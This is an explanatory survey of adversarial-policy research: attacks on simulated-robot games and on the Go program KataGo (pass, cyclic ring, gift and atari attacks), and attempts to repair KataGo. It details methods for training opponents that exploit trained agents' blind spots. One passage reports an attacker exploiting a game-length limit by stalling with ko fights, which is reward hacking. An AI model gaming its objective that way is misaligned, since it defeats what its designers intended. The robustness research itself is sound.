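The runner may fall because it has rarely seen an opponent lying down. Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation by recording the victim's activations, the outputs of the units inside its network. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions to activations from 20,000 time steps against an ordinary opponent, then used this model to measure how likely the activations recorded against other opponents were. The adversarial policies produced the least likely activations, so they pushed the network into unusual internal states.

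But an opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely, and it won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. So did an opponent that applied no force to its joints. Most unfamiliar positions are harmless, and the attacker's training found some of the few that are not. Testing an agent against random behaviour can therefore make it look robust when it is not. Unusual activations are also of limited use as a warning of attack, because harmless opponents can cause them too. In Sumo Humans, even ordinary opponents that were new to the model produced activations as unusual as the random one did.

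The four players in the masking test also beat one another in a circle. The masked runner beats the adversarial blocker, which beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the masked runner. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) suggests that this may be why self-play left the victims vulnerable. Self-play relies on the assumption that players can be ranked, so that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. These networks did not follow that pattern, unlike human wrestlers, among whom professionals reliably beat amateurs.

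### How much of the observation the attacker controls

Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims become easier to attack as the opponent controls more of their observation. An opponent's joint positions fill 24 entries of the observation in Sumo Humans but only 15 in Sumo Ants, and the attack did much worse against the ants. This is weak evidence on its own, because the two bodies differ in other ways. For example, the four-legged ants are steadier than the two-legged humans.

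Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a more controlled comparison in Simple Push. Here one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other must work it out from the first player's movements. The attack failed in the original game. The researchers then let each player send the other a message from a fixed set at every step. The messages affected neither movement nor reward, so an optimal player would ignore them. The attack still failed with a set of 10 messages but succeeded with 50 or more, because the opponent could use the messages to confuse the victim.

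The same researchers also found adversarial policies in Laser Tag, a simple grid game, without adding any messages. A large observation therefore helps the attacker but isn't always necessary. But the Laser Tag attacks needed much more training relative to their victims. The victims had trained for 25 million time steps, and attackers needed nearly 15 million on average to overtake them, and failed against some victims.

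### Retraining the victims

Gleave and colleagues tried the obvious defence of training the victim against its attacker. For the runner in You Shall Not Pass, this cut the attacker's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10. A runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to get past an ordinary blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent largely avoided this, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

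They then froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack. The new attacker won 88 per cent of games, so the defence had stopped one opponent but not the method. It did change how the attacker won. The new attacker lay flat and tripped the runner up, and Gleave and colleagues took the need for physical contact as a sign of progress. (Go researchers later tried repeated rounds of such retraining on KataGo.)

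Czempin and Gleave tried to prevent the problem by training each victim against a population of opponents. In Laser Tag, a population of 80 nearly doubled the training an attacker needed to overtake the victim, but attackers that kept training still overtook it on average. The defence used about 80 times as much computation as self-play. In Simple Push, two opponents gave as much protection as 16, perhaps because that game has only a few broad strategies. Even this modest protection could help if a server limits how many games the attacker can play.

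### Were the victims just weak players?

The victims may have lost partly because they were bad at their games. Random and lifeless goalkeepers won 30 to 50 per cent of games in Kick and Defend, which suggests that the kickers were weak. Self-play had also clearly stopped well short of optimal play, since the attack could not have worked against an optimal player.

But lack of skill doesn't explain the main result. The runner lost 86 per cent of games to the adversarial blocker but won 99 per cent when it couldn't see the blocker, so it was able to run past a robot lying on the ground. Greater skill doesn't necessarily remove this kind of weakness either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a similar adversarial policy that defeats KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

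The size of the effect is less certain. Gleave and colleagues' 86 per cent win rate comes from the best of five attackers trained with different random seeds. An independent reimplementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reached 71 per cent in the same game. Bui and colleagues measured 56 per cent for the method, and Guo and colleagues' figures imply 52 per cent. Ordinary blockers won 38 and 40 per cent of games in the last two studies, so the typical gain may be closer to 15 percentage points than to 40.

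### Stronger attacks on the same games

Later attacks did better in some games. Guo and colleagues noted that many games are not strictly zero-sum, because both players may lose points for a draw or earn points along the way, so an attacker that only increases its own reward may do the victim little harm. They trained their attacker to maximise the difference between the two players' expected returns, which requires knowing the victim's rewards. In StarCraft II, it won 98 per cent of games, compared with 31 per cent for the earlier method.

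Not all of that success came from confusing the victim. When the researchers masked the StarCraft II victim, it still lost 76 per cent of games to the new attacker, which suggests that the attacker was partly outplaying it. In Sumo Ants, the rules give a draw to a player that falls without having touched its opponent, so the attacker learned to throw itself to the ground.

Bui and colleagues added a network that learns to imitate the victim. Its prediction of the victim's next action becomes part of the attacker's input. They compared the methods over 1,000 games per pairing. The figures in brackets include draws.

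| Game | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% (29%) | 48% (49%) | 80% (80%) | 89% (90%) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 36% (77%) | 72% (87%) |
| Sumo Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 2% (81%) | 3% (80%) |

Gleave and colleagues changed the original sumo rules so that a wrestler that falls untouched loses instead of drawing. This probably explains why their method scores only 22 per cent in the sumo rows but 61 per cent with draws included, close to the 63 per cent in their slides. In Sumo Ants, every attack wins less often than an ordinary opponent, and the two newer attacks mostly force draws.

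Retraining against a stronger attack also protects a victim better. In StarCraft II, a victim that Guo and colleagues retrained against the older attack avoided defeat in only 4 per cent of games against the newer one. A victim retrained against the newer attack avoided defeat in 89 per cent of games against that attack and 99 per cent against the older one. However, Czempin and Gleave point out that Guo and colleagues did not train a fresh attacker against the retrained victims, a test that Gleave and colleagues' runner had failed.

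### Results from 2025 and 2026

More varied training has not eliminated this vulnerability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments on the fighting game Street Fighter with several multi-agent training methods, including league play and policy-space response oracles, a method that repeatedly trains a new best response to a mixture of earlier policies. Policies from these two methods were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. But an attacker trained with proximal policy optimisation eventually won more than half its games against the frozen policies from every method.

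Language models can now do some of the work of designing an attack. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Tian and colleagues used one language model to write candidate reward functions for the attacker and another to pick the best after short training runs. For sumo, the rewards included a penalty for tilting and a bonus for unbalancing the opponent. The method then identifies the moments when a random action would harm the victim most and trains the attacker to focus on them. It outperformed earlier attacks, but it assumes that the attacker can see everything the victim observes, and a rival on a real road could not.

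In cooperative games, an attacker can ruin the result by refusing to help. In one coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), the standard attack reduced every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins, which doesn't show a flaw in the victims. The researchers therefore required the attacker to behave in a way that would be sensible with at least some partner. In a different game, a self-play policy scored 240 with its usual partner but only 4.6 with a partner that met this condition, which is much better evidence of a flaw in the policy.

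Researchers have also found weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for varied game situations that a trained agent handles badly. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) removes some of the agent's actions. In small poker games, removing carefully chosen actions did 2.2 to 4.8 times as much damage as removing random ones, and the gap was wider in the larger game. Further training did not restore the agents' performance.

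Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked with bystanders, agents that share the victims' surroundings but take no part in their task. The bystanders cannot see the victims' rewards, so they learn from visible signs of failure, namely damage and delay. They cut the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft II maps, by 80 per cent on a simulated highway and by 40 per cent at a simulated junction. A bystander can delay others just by getting in the way, so these figures alone do not show that the victims were confused in the way the runner in You Shall Not Pass was. Masking the bystanders from the victims' observations would help distinguish obstruction from confusion.

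## How weak opponents beat the Go program KataGo

The simulated wrestlers and runners were not outstanding at their games, so their defeats did not show whether a very strong agent could lose the same way. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was a much harder target. Professional Go players use it to study. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues began training opponents to beat it. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reports that these opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at a setting where it is stronger than any human player.

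### The rules that matter

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, then removes its stones from the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, or "alive". To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in one has no liberties while the other is open. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, unless it can first capture some of the stones around it.

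A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty point that only its own stones enclose. White usually gets a few extra points for moving second (6.5 in these experiments). Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs usually play by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip this step and leave almost every stone on the board.

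### How KataGo chooses a move

Like AlphaZero, KataGo guides its tree search with move probabilities, from its policy network, and an estimate of the chance of winning, from its value network. (The two share most of their layers.) The search explores possible continuations, one new position at a time. It starts from the current board and, whenever it is KataGo's turn in position $x$, follows the move to the position $c$ with the highest value of

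$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over the positions examined so far from $c$ onwards, $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $S$ counts the positions examined in each branch, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely explored. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view. Once KataGo has used up its visits, it favours the move it explored most.

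Search can correct the network's mistakes, but the network also influences which moves the search examines. If the value network rates several moves equally, the search visits them roughly in proportion to their policy probabilities, so a move with a probability of 1 per cent gets about 41 out of 4,096 visits. If the network evaluates a whole type of position incorrectly, the search has to read far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

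KataGo learns by self-play like AlphaZero, with some additions. For example, the network also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, which speeds up training. Wu added some knowledge by hand, such as whether a player can capture a group in a ladder, a zigzag chase that may run across the board.

Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the network they attacked plays like a weak professional, and that it becomes superhuman at about 128 visits a move. At 512 visits, they estimate that it is more than 600 rating points above the best human, which would mean winning about 97 per cent of games. These estimates come from a chain of matches between programs, linked to human players through ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

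### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

As in Gleave and colleagues' attack on the simulated wrestlers, the victim is frozen and the attacker can only make legal moves. During training, the attacker can also submit any board position to the victim's network and receive the output, but it has no access to the weights. Anyone can get this "grey-box access" to KataGo because the program is public.

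The attacker's network starts with random weights. It has 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and each evaluation takes about a forty-eighth as much computation. It trains by playing against KataGo but learns only from the positions where it is the one to move. If it also learned from KataGo's turns, it would learn to imitate KataGo instead of finding ways to beat it.

The attacker also uses tree search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, but the attacker's network would predict KataGo's replies incorrectly. So when the search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it samples the reply from KataGo's own policy network. The attacker can then plan around the moves KataGo is likely to make, including its blunders.

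The prediction is imperfect because it leaves out the victim's search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's search at each of these positions, but it takes much more compute. An attacker with 600 visits that simulates 100 victim visits each time needs about 60,000 extra visits per move.

A network with random weights would lose nearly every game against a strong KataGo and learn little about how to win. The researchers therefore used a curriculum, a series of increasingly hard opponents. KataGo's old networks are public, so training could begin against an early one playing without search. When the attacker won more than half its games, it moved to a later network. After it reached the strongest one, the researchers raised the victim's visits in steps, from 2 to 131,072, and required a win rate of 75 per cent before each step.

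Training the strongest attacker took about 2,223 days of computation on one V100 graphics card, or about six years, which would be expensive for a hobbyist. Training KataGo's network took at least 15,881 days, so the attack used at most 14 per cent as much computation. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation, won 94 per cent of games against KataGo when it searched with 4,096 visits per move.

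### The pass attack

The first successful attacker took much less compute to train, about 20 days on one GPU. It secures one corner, lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board and scatters a few stones there. It then passes, and KataGo passes too, which ends the game.

Human players would call the attacker's scattered stones dead, and KataGo would win easily. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the stones stay on the board. The large empty areas around them border both colours, so they count for neither side, and the attacker wins with the points from its corner.

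This attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

The researchers had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and it lost under rules that it had often used in training. This counts against the objection that KataGo passed because it was following human conventions. The attack's main limitation is that it hardly works against search. Its win rate fell to 15 per cent when KataGo had 8 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32 visits. Even the version that simulated KataGo's search won only 8 per cent of games at 16 visits.

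Wang and colleagues patched the fault with a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own completely safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games, and the patch made KataGo only slightly weaker in normal play. But the patch also created a new weakness in standoffs called seki, where whichever side moves first loses its stones. KataGo should pass in these positions, but the patch forces it to play. Another attacker, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up such standoffs.

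### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program. At first it won by capturing groups in no clear pattern. After about 270 million training steps, it had mostly settled on one method, which also works against the unpatched program. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's value network rates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved.

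Wang and colleagues analyse one typical game, in which the attacker played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move. White's opening moves were poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent.

At move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. This group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White played close to the edges and left the centre to Black. This may have helped later, because a program that is already strong in an area can ignore many of its opponent's moves there.

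From move 74, White used the "dead" stones as part of a trap. Black's stones in the upper left had formed a ring around them, and over roughly the next hundred moves White surrounded this ring from the outside. The white stones in the middle kept Black from simply making eyes there.

Until White's move 189, Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The researchers think someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move, but KataGo missed it. Black never recovered, although the game lasted another 109 moves after move 189.

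In other games too, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

The attacker loses heavily when its trap fails. In the sample games against 4,096 visits on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, most of the attacker's wins are by more than 100 points, and its two losses are by 155.5 and 231.5. KataGo may not have detected the danger even in the games it won. In all ten of the attacker's losses that the researchers studied, KataGo had built a ring or something very close to one. In four of them, the attacker had a chance to capture the ring but played the wrong move. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that would also have made sense for finishing off a won game.

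### How much search helps

The attacker used 600 visits a move in all of these matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but even at 10 million visits it lost most of its games to an opponent that examined about one position for every 17,000 KataGo examined. At that setting, a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. The last two figures are rough because they come from only 50 games each. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the opponent's win rate at 10 million visits is about 58 to 84 per cent.

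The researchers also took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten, so search does improve its judgement of these positions.

But an attacker that trains against more search can learn to set longer traps. With 1,600 visits, KataGo lost the ring an average of 6.4 moves after its last chance to save it. When the fully trained attacker faced KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. Each additional move multiplies the number of sequences that KataGo has to examine. The researchers also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. These positions were hard cases because KataGo had already failed them once, but no normal game allows nearly that much search.

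### A novice beats the attacker, and an expert copies it

Tony Wang, a novice at Go, won both of his games against the cyclic attacker, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the project's *Human games*. He also won both games against the pass attacker, each by more than 250 points. The cyclic attacker played over 2,300 games in a month on KGS, a public Go server, and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

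This comparison is slightly unfair to the attacker, because its search predicted Wang's replies as if Wang were KataGo. A better model of its opponent might have helped, but its poor opening moves would still be a handicap against anyone who could see the trap. It beats KataGo by exploiting a specific fault rather than by playing better Go.

People can exploit the same fault. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without help from a computer. He first places a small group and lets the program surround it, so that the program's stones form a ring. He then surrounds the ring and makes sure he can capture it before the program reacts. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

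Pelrine beat KataGo when it used 100,000 visits per move. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest program available there. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program was far enough ahead to win anyway. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, which are free stones placed on the board before the game. A human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

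Pelrine's success shows that the attack is a general plan rather than one exact sequence of moves, which would have failed as soon as KataGo varied its replies. It also means that the computationally intensive training has to be done only once. Pelrine needed the records of the attacker's games, but no access to KataGo's network while he played.

### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues also tested their attacker, without further training, against two other programs built on AlphaZero's approach. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low compared with its 97 per cent against KataGo, but remarkable for a beginner-level player. The attacker's search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so it was again modelling the wrong opponent.

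Human players did much better, since they could adapt the attack to each program. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits and won six of nine games when it used 4,096. Others have used the cyclic attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The automated attacker's low win rates therefore seem to reflect how closely it had fitted its moves to KataGo, and the other programs share the underlying weakness.

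The final attacker did poorly against one very early KataGo network, although that network is far weaker at Go. The researchers suggest that this network plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these moves happen to save the ring.

Timbers and colleagues (2022) independently trained an attacker in a similar way against a private copy of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90 per cent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays between the level of a top-300 professional and slightly above the best human. That makes it a weaker target than KataGo, but the result shows that another group's program also had exploitable faults.

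### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional layers, in which each point on the board receives information only from the points right next to it. To find out how many liberties a long group has, the network has to pass counts from stone to stone over many layers.

Counting liberties is easy in a straight line of stones. A running count moves along the line in each direction, adding each stone's liberties, and the two counts together give the total. The method also works for groups with branches. In a ring, however, the count returns to its starting point and includes the same liberties again, because nothing marks them as already counted. A ring with 10 liberties would appear to have 20 after two laps and 30 after three. The network would then rate a group in serious danger as very safe.

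In a discussion of the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu added that self-play does little to push the network towards a better method. He guessed that fewer than one natural game in 1,000 contains a large ring that is not already safe for other reasons. If so, KataGo could misjudge every such ring and lose at most one extra game in 1,000. A method that handles rings correctly would use more of the network's capacity for almost no gain. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation was broadly right.

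Experiments support part of this account. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring intact in one and broken in the other. The difference had almost no effect on the score, the best moves or the number of liberties, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. A few channels deep in the network, each a grid of numbers covering the board, also differed sharply between the two boards. The same channels changed after KataGo's developers added a small number of ring positions to its training, although the added training did not stop newly trained attackers.

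This is good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error, but weaker evidence for double counting, which nobody has traced through the network step by step. KataGo also receives liberty counts as a hand-coded input, so it should not have to work out all of them itself. The mistake may be in a related calculation, such as how many moves it would take to capture the group.

A rival explanation is that the convolutional architecture causes the vulnerability. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the cyclic attack works against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, all of which use convolutional networks. But such programs also tend to learn from self-play, in which large rings are rare, so these results alone cannot show whether the architecture or the training is responsible. The same team also built a Go program with a vision transformer, which lacks the strictly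 local information flow of a convolutional network, and it was vulnerable too.

Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. Rarity is the better-supported cause, but it is not a complete explanation. Almost every Go position after the opening is new to KataGo, and it handles most of them very well because what it has learned from other positions carries over. Something must stop that learning from carrying over to rings. In Wu's account, convolution makes the faulty method easy to learn, and self-play provides too few rings to correct it.

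### Is KataGo superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts the human victories as genuine. Its title implies that if strong amateurs can reliably beat the best programs, the programs are not superhuman. The amateurs had help, because a computer search found the strategy, but human players also prepare with computers, and a chess player's win still counts when a computer helped find a strong opening move. Pelrine also had to understand the plan and carry it out himself on boards he had never seen.

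Others still use the word "superhuman" but qualify it. Gleave told Scientific American in 2024 (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*) that his team now says "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could gain against a player. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two perfect players who take each colour equally often will each score 0.5 on average. An attacker that wins 97.3 per cent of such games against KataGo at 4,096 visits gains 0.473 over that average, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.473. The maximum is 0.5, for a player that some opponent can beat every time. A complete beginner's exploitability would also be close to 0.5, so it is a very poor measure of how good a player is in ordinary games.

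In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points. He won the last game by 11.5 points. That game astonished the Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed about the match in *go lives*. Accounts of the match describe Shin playing memorised openings and carefully defending his early lead, with no sign of the cyclic attack.

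KataGo was not at full strength. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reported that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours. Morse added that some of KataGo's special settings for handicap games had been turned down. Even so, the result suggests that KataGo's advantage over the best human in normal play is smaller than many people assumed. KataGo is still stronger, since Shin started well ahead and still lost one game.

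Wu's wording fits KataGo's results both in ordinary play and under attack. In ordinary play, the world's best player took a two-stone head start against KataGo and won narrowly. With the cyclic attack, an amateur could give a customised KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win. "Superhuman" fairly describes the program's results against opponents who play normal Go, but those results do not predict how it will do against someone looking for its faults.

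## Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, after researchers had shown that a weak opponent could beat it by surrounding a ring of its stones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They put KataGo through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and they built a Go program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. The ring-position training and the alternating rounds both stopped the original attack, but none of the three repairs withstood new attackers trained against it.

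Go should be a favourable place to fix such a fault. An attacker can choose only among legal moves, and because the game is zero-sum, playing well and being hard to exploit do not conflict. People can also counter the attack easily by capturing the small enemy group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that would not make game-losing blunders an ordinary player would avoid, that would take a lot of computation to exploit, and that would correct its own mistakes when given more time to search.

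Their attackers used the same method as the original attacker, again with 600 visits per move. Most started from an earlier attacker's network instead of random weights. Each compute share below includes that earlier training and is a fraction of the total compute used to train the victim.

### Self-play from ring positions

Ordinary self-play games start from an empty board and seldom produce a large ring. KataGo's developers can instead start a game from a chosen position and have the program play both sides from there. If the ring dies, the result corrects the value network's estimate that it was safe. They had already done this with other rare positions, including the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening.

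From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions modelled on the attacker's games. Go players online then found other rings that fooled KataGo. The developers added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker's win rate fell sharply after several hundred million more training steps and eventually reached zero.

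New attackers did much better. Dashes mark search levels with no stated win rate.

| KataGo network | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| May 2023 | Re-tuned cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | Re-tuned cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
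| December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the original attacker's share at up to 14 per cent. The figure here is lower because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

KataGo plays at a superhuman level in all of these tests. The researchers estimate that the December 2023 and May 2024 networks exceed the best human rating with only 64 visits a move. Each row has a different attacker, so the attackers' rising win rates at 4,096 visits do not mean that ring training made KataGo worse. The attacker that beat the December 2023 network started from the May 2023 attacker and trained for another 1,098 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics card).

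That attacker also varied its play much less than the original, building nearly the same small group inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the added training left fewer rings that could fool KataGo, so the attacker had to aim for one of those.

### The gift attack

One new attacker learned to make KataGo give away two stones, without using a ring. To encourage variety, the researchers had started its training from an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet settled on rings.

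KataGo adds a stone next to a lone one, and the attacker captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids to prevent endless repetition. The attacker sets up the board so that capturing the two stones revives one of its own dead groups. The blunder is strange because KataGo trained under this rule, receives an input that marks the moves the rule makes illegal, and would gain nothing by giving up the stones even without the rule.

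The gift attack works well at 512 visits, but its success rate falls sharply above about 1,024. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had earlier copied the cyclic attack by hand, used the gift attack to beat KataGo at one visit a move but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. The researchers think the trap works only if KataGo examines the relevant part of the board enough to choose the gift, but not enough to find the resulting loss a few moves later. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, which makes the danger harder to find by search.

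Training this attacker also exposed a loophole in the researchers' set-up. They stopped training games after 900 moves and gave the win to the player ahead on the board. The attacker learned to prolong games with ko fights, in which the players take turns capturing single stones, and 59 per cent of its games reached the limit. The stalling ended only after the researchers counted such games as worse than the heaviest normal defeat.

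In February 2024, David Wu, KataGo's lead developer, added positions from the gift attacker and the latest cyclic attacker to KataGo's training. The gift attacker then lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker won only 3 per cent of its games against that network at 4,096 visits. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misevaluated the gift positions, so the fault was probably not new.

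Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days against the patched network. This produced the large-ring attacker in the table, which builds long, oblong rings. The extra training took less than 1 per cent of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train KataGo by then, and the attacker's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

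KataGo's developers also wanted to protect its ordinary strength, so they used few ring positions. Tseng and colleagues used more adversarial training, starting with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they first trained the victim, with 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest in self-play. When the victim's win rate levelled off, they froze it and trained the attacker against it to produce the opponent for the next round.

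Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained on. It could also still defend against earlier attackers, whose games stayed in its training data. However, the victims remained vulnerable at only 4 visits.

The training somewhat weakened the program's ordinary play. When both programs used 4,096 visits, the final victim lost 66 per cent of its games to the 2022 network it had started from. The researchers estimated that the victim was still far stronger than any human.

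They then tested the final victim against three attackers that it had never met.

| Attack on the final victim | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Atari attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Stalling attacker | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The ninth-round attacker had trained only against victims with up to 512 visits, but its method still worked against a victim with 65,536 visits, which examines over 100 positions for each one the attacker examines. The attacker's training compute, 26 per cent of the victim's, includes all nine rounds of attack training and the training of the original attacker. The last round took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4 per cent of the victim's total.

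All nine attackers captured rings, but the rings and the groups inside them varied in size and position. The second-round attacker put a very large group inside the ring. In rounds four to six, the attacker claimed an area first and let the victim enter it, so that the victim's advance cut off the inner group and closed the ring. The ninth-round attacker used a small diamond of stones. Every variation depended on the same idea, and a person who understood one of these attacks could almost certainly defend against all of them, but the victims' training did not carry over in the same way.

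The ninth-round attacker also beat the December 2023 network from KataGo's main training, which it had never trained against. It won 66 per cent of games at 256 visits and 36 per cent at 4,096. The two networks shared a weakness even though they had learned from different sets of rings.

### The atari attack

The ninth-round attacker had the advantage of training against every earlier version of the victim. An outsider would normally have only the finished program. To test that case, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against only the final victim, starting from the same early network as the gift attacker.

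This attacker rediscovered the ring attack, but it also leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It also leads the victim to connect parts of its ring with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between the pairs, which leaves two empty points side by side. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner can play on the other to keep the pairs connected, so the shape is usually strong.

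The attacker surrounds the ring and then threatens to split one of the joints. The victim makes the usual connecting move, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the attacker captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved it by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

This attacker passed a 60 per cent win rate at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original attacker had needed to reach that level against the undefended network. But its win rate fell with more search, from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096, and at 8,192 the attacker could not win. The win rate of the stalling attacker, which passes on its first few turns before building a ring, fell in almost the same way.

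More search therefore gave the final victim real protection against these two attackers, but it is less clear that it would protect against other outside attackers. The atari attacker's progress had levelled off, but the original cyclic attacker also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. The ninth-round attacker shows that methods like this still exist against the final victim.

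### A vision transformer in place of convolution

For their third repair, Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer to test whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional layers, which pass information only between neighbouring points. The transformer divides the board into patches of two points by two, and each patch can draw on information from all the others in every layer. If slow, local information flow were the whole problem, a transformer should evaluate rings much better.

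The researchers trained their network from scratch, entirely on self-play games. The final network had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train, less than 3 per cent of the compute used for KataGo's 2022 network. It needed much more search than KataGo to play well. They estimate its rating was just below the best human rating at 32,768 visits and above it at 65,536.

Games against people broadly supported that estimate. The program reached ninth place on the Go server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, the corner opening that KataGo's developers had covered with hand-made positions. The transformer was trained without those positions, and the weakness reappeared.

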